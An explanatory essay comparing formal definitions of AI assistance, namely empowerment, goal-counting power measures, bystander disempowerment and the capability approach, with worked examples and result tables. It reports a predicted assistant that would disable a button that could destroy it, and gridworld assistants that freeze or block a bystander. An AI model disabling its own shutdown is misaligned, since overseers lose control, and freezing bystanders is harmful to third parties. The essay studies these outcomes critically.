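In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove that an assistant that maximizes empowerment can leave a person unable to reach any of their goals. In one example, a person has three steps and one of four possible goals. The assistant can clear the way to the goals, or block it and turn on a board of seven switches unrelated to the goals.

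With the board, the person can flip one switch or none at each step, which gives eight options per step and 8³ = 512 possible sequences, or 9 bits. With the way clear, they can reach any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or reach none, which gives only 13 sequences, or 3.7 bits. The assistant therefore chooses the board, and more switches would raise the board's score further.

Effective empowerment avoids this mistake if the person ignores the switches, because their actual behaviour then has no influence. But it doesn't change when labels are swapped. Suppose a drinks machine serves tea when people press "coffee" and coffee when they press "tea". People have just as much influence as with the correct labels, because the button still determines the drink, but they get the wrong drink until they learn about the swap. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues similarly prove that the information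 events give about a person's goal stays the same if an interface swaps the goals.

People also give up options on purpose. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that having a child limits a family's choice of holidays, and that nobody wants an assistant that stops people from having children.

### Counting goals instead of outcomes

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, avoid the switches and the swapped labels by counting the goals a person could attain. Their measure of a person's power is

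log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all possible goals. C(g) is the chance that the person would reach goal g if they pursued it, reduced for delay, and ζ sets how much reliability matters. If someone can choose among k certain goals, their power is log₂ k bits. With ζ at 2, four goals that they would each reach half of the time count the same as one certain goal. The board of switches now adds nothing, while clearing the way to the four goals is worth 2 bits.

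The assistant still doesn't need to know which goal the person has, but it does need a list of possible goals and a model of how people would pursue each one, mistakes included. Heitzig and Potham show that such an assistant would avoid overwhelming people with choices. For a Boltzmann-rational person, the best menu has about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, which is 19 if β is 3 and ζ is 2. By the same model, the person would pick what they wanted from this menu only slightly more than half the time. A designer who finds that too unreliable can raise ζ.

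They also predict that the assistant would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, because permanently losing its help would reduce people's power. This is an awkward result for a measure meant to keep people in control.

### When the user gains and a bystander loses

All these measures so far cover only the person the assistant serves. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, study what happens to a bystander who shares the space. (In the games with several principals, the assistant was trying to serve everyone.) They define the bystander's loss as

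bystander's empowerment with a reference assistant − bystander's empowerment with the actual assistant

where both terms are totals over the whole game. If the loss is positive, the assistant *disempowers* the bystander.

Their theorem concerns *local trade-off actions*. Compared with what the reference assistant would do in the same state, such an action raises the user's present and future empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least δ. Let η now be how much more often the actual assistant takes these actions, added up over the game with later steps discounted. Let ε be the most that the bystander could gain from everything else the assistant does. The assistant disempowers the bystander if

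ηδ > ε

For example, ten extra trade-off actions that each take away at least 0.2 bits remove at least 2 bits in total, enough to offset any other gains of up to 2 bits. The theorem mostly adds up gains and losses, and it doesn't predict when an assistant will learn to take such actions. But it shows that the outcome depends on the assistant's policy as well as on the layout of the space.

Yang and colleagues tested this on small grids where a user and a bystander walk to changing goals and the assistant moves boxes that may block them. One assistant maximized the user's effective empowerment, while another inferred the user's goal and helped them reach it. The table shows how often each disempowered the bystander in 100 random layouts.

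| What the assistant can do | Maximizes empowerment | Infers the goal |
|---|---|---|
| push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| move any box | 31% | 58% |
| move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Inferring the user's goal did not protect bystanders, and the assistant that inferred it was much worse for them when it could freeze them. Yang and colleagues suggest that freezing the bystander was useful because the bystander's movements got in the way of the inferred goal. The other assistant assumed that the bystander would move at random when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it had less reason to interfere with the bystander.

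The rates depend on the baseline, as earlier measures of help do. The reference assistant moved at random, and random moves can free a trapped bystander. In some layouts, the bystander started in a corner behind a box and the trained assistant left the box there, so the bystander was no worse off than with no assistant.

One remedy is to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the change raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of them and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward.

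A plain sum lets a large gain for one person make up for another person's loss. Heitzig and Potham instead combine people's power as

−log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × power)

where the sum is over people and ξ controls how strongly the formula protects those with the least. With ξ at 2, if one person loses their last choice between two goals, no gain can make up for it when it goes to only three others who had the same choice. The designer still has to choose ξ and decide who counts.

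### Freedoms and life plans

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the *capability approach*, which judges how well off people are by what they are able to do and be. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) turns it into a formal definition of assistance. In this model, what a person can do depends on their resources, their characteristics and the society they live in. A book in a library is a resource, but reading it also requires eyesight, knowledge of the language and a way to get to the library. The set Q contains every way of living open to the person, given their resources, characteristics and society.

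An assistant that only adds something to Q provides a "weak" benefit, as when a smart speaker saves someone from reaching for their phone to play music. An interaction counts as assistance only if it improves the person's real freedom or advances their life plans. *Real freedom* consists of the ways of living in Q that give the person at least a minimum level of basic capabilities, such as health, bodily integrity and practical reason. To advance someone's life plans, an assistant must leave them with something at least as good as each of their best existing options, and with something better than at least one of them. A meal planner could do this for an older person who loves to cook but has begun to lose track of the shopping.

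This definition handles the cases that cause problems for empowerment. The switches are at most a weak benefit, and blocking every goal to provide them would be impermissible if it left the person's life plans worse off. A family that wants a child can be better off having one, even if it loses some holiday options.

London and Heidari rate each way of living separately on each of the person's life goals. They don't add up the ratings, because that would assume that everything in a life can be traded off on one scale. One option is better than another only if it is better for at least one goal and worse for none. Suppose someone's best option rates 5 for career and 5 for family, and an assistant opens up another that rates 7 and 4. London and Heidari say that opening up a new way to pursue a life plan is assistance, but their formula doesn't count this one, because it rates lower for family.

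Assistance can also mean overruling someone. London and Heidari give an example in which a friend drags you off a subway train because you were too busy talking to notice that it was going the wrong way. They consider this justified if the friend knows what you would choose, you are unaware of some relevant fact, there is no time to tell you, and the action is proportionate, which stopping the whole train would not be.

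The friend has to know what you want, and so does anyone who applies the life-plan definition. That definition even requires knowing your considered values, which may differ from the desires you act on. London and Heidari treat these values as fixed, so they don't settle which version of Bob to listen to. They intend their model to help designers and ethicists discuss what a system should do, and don't intend machines to apply its criteria automatically.

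### What each definition needs in advance

| Definition | What someone must supply | What the assistant can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance game | the possible values of θ, their prior probabilities and a model of how people with each θ behave | knowing the person's θ at the start |
| Empowerment | which outcomes count as different, how far ahead to look and whose influence to increase | any model of goals or rewards |
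| Capability approach | the basic capabilities and their minimum levels, the person's considered values and their circumstances | a single scale of reward |

Empowerment requires the least knowledge about the individual, but the designer's description of the world then largely determines what counts as help, as θ does in an assistance game. If the description includes the position of every speck of dust, an assistant scores higher for giving people control over dust. In an assistance game, what counts as help also depends on the designer's model of human behaviour, because observation alone can't separate what people want from the mistakes they make.

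Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the assistant weights each possible goal by how likely the person is to have it and updates the weights as it watches the person. With equal weights that never change, it would keep as many goals as possible within reach. If nearly all the weight moved to one goal, it would behave like the assistant in an assistance game. The weights could also drift back towards equality over time, so an assistant that had learned what someone wanted last year would still leave them room to want something else.
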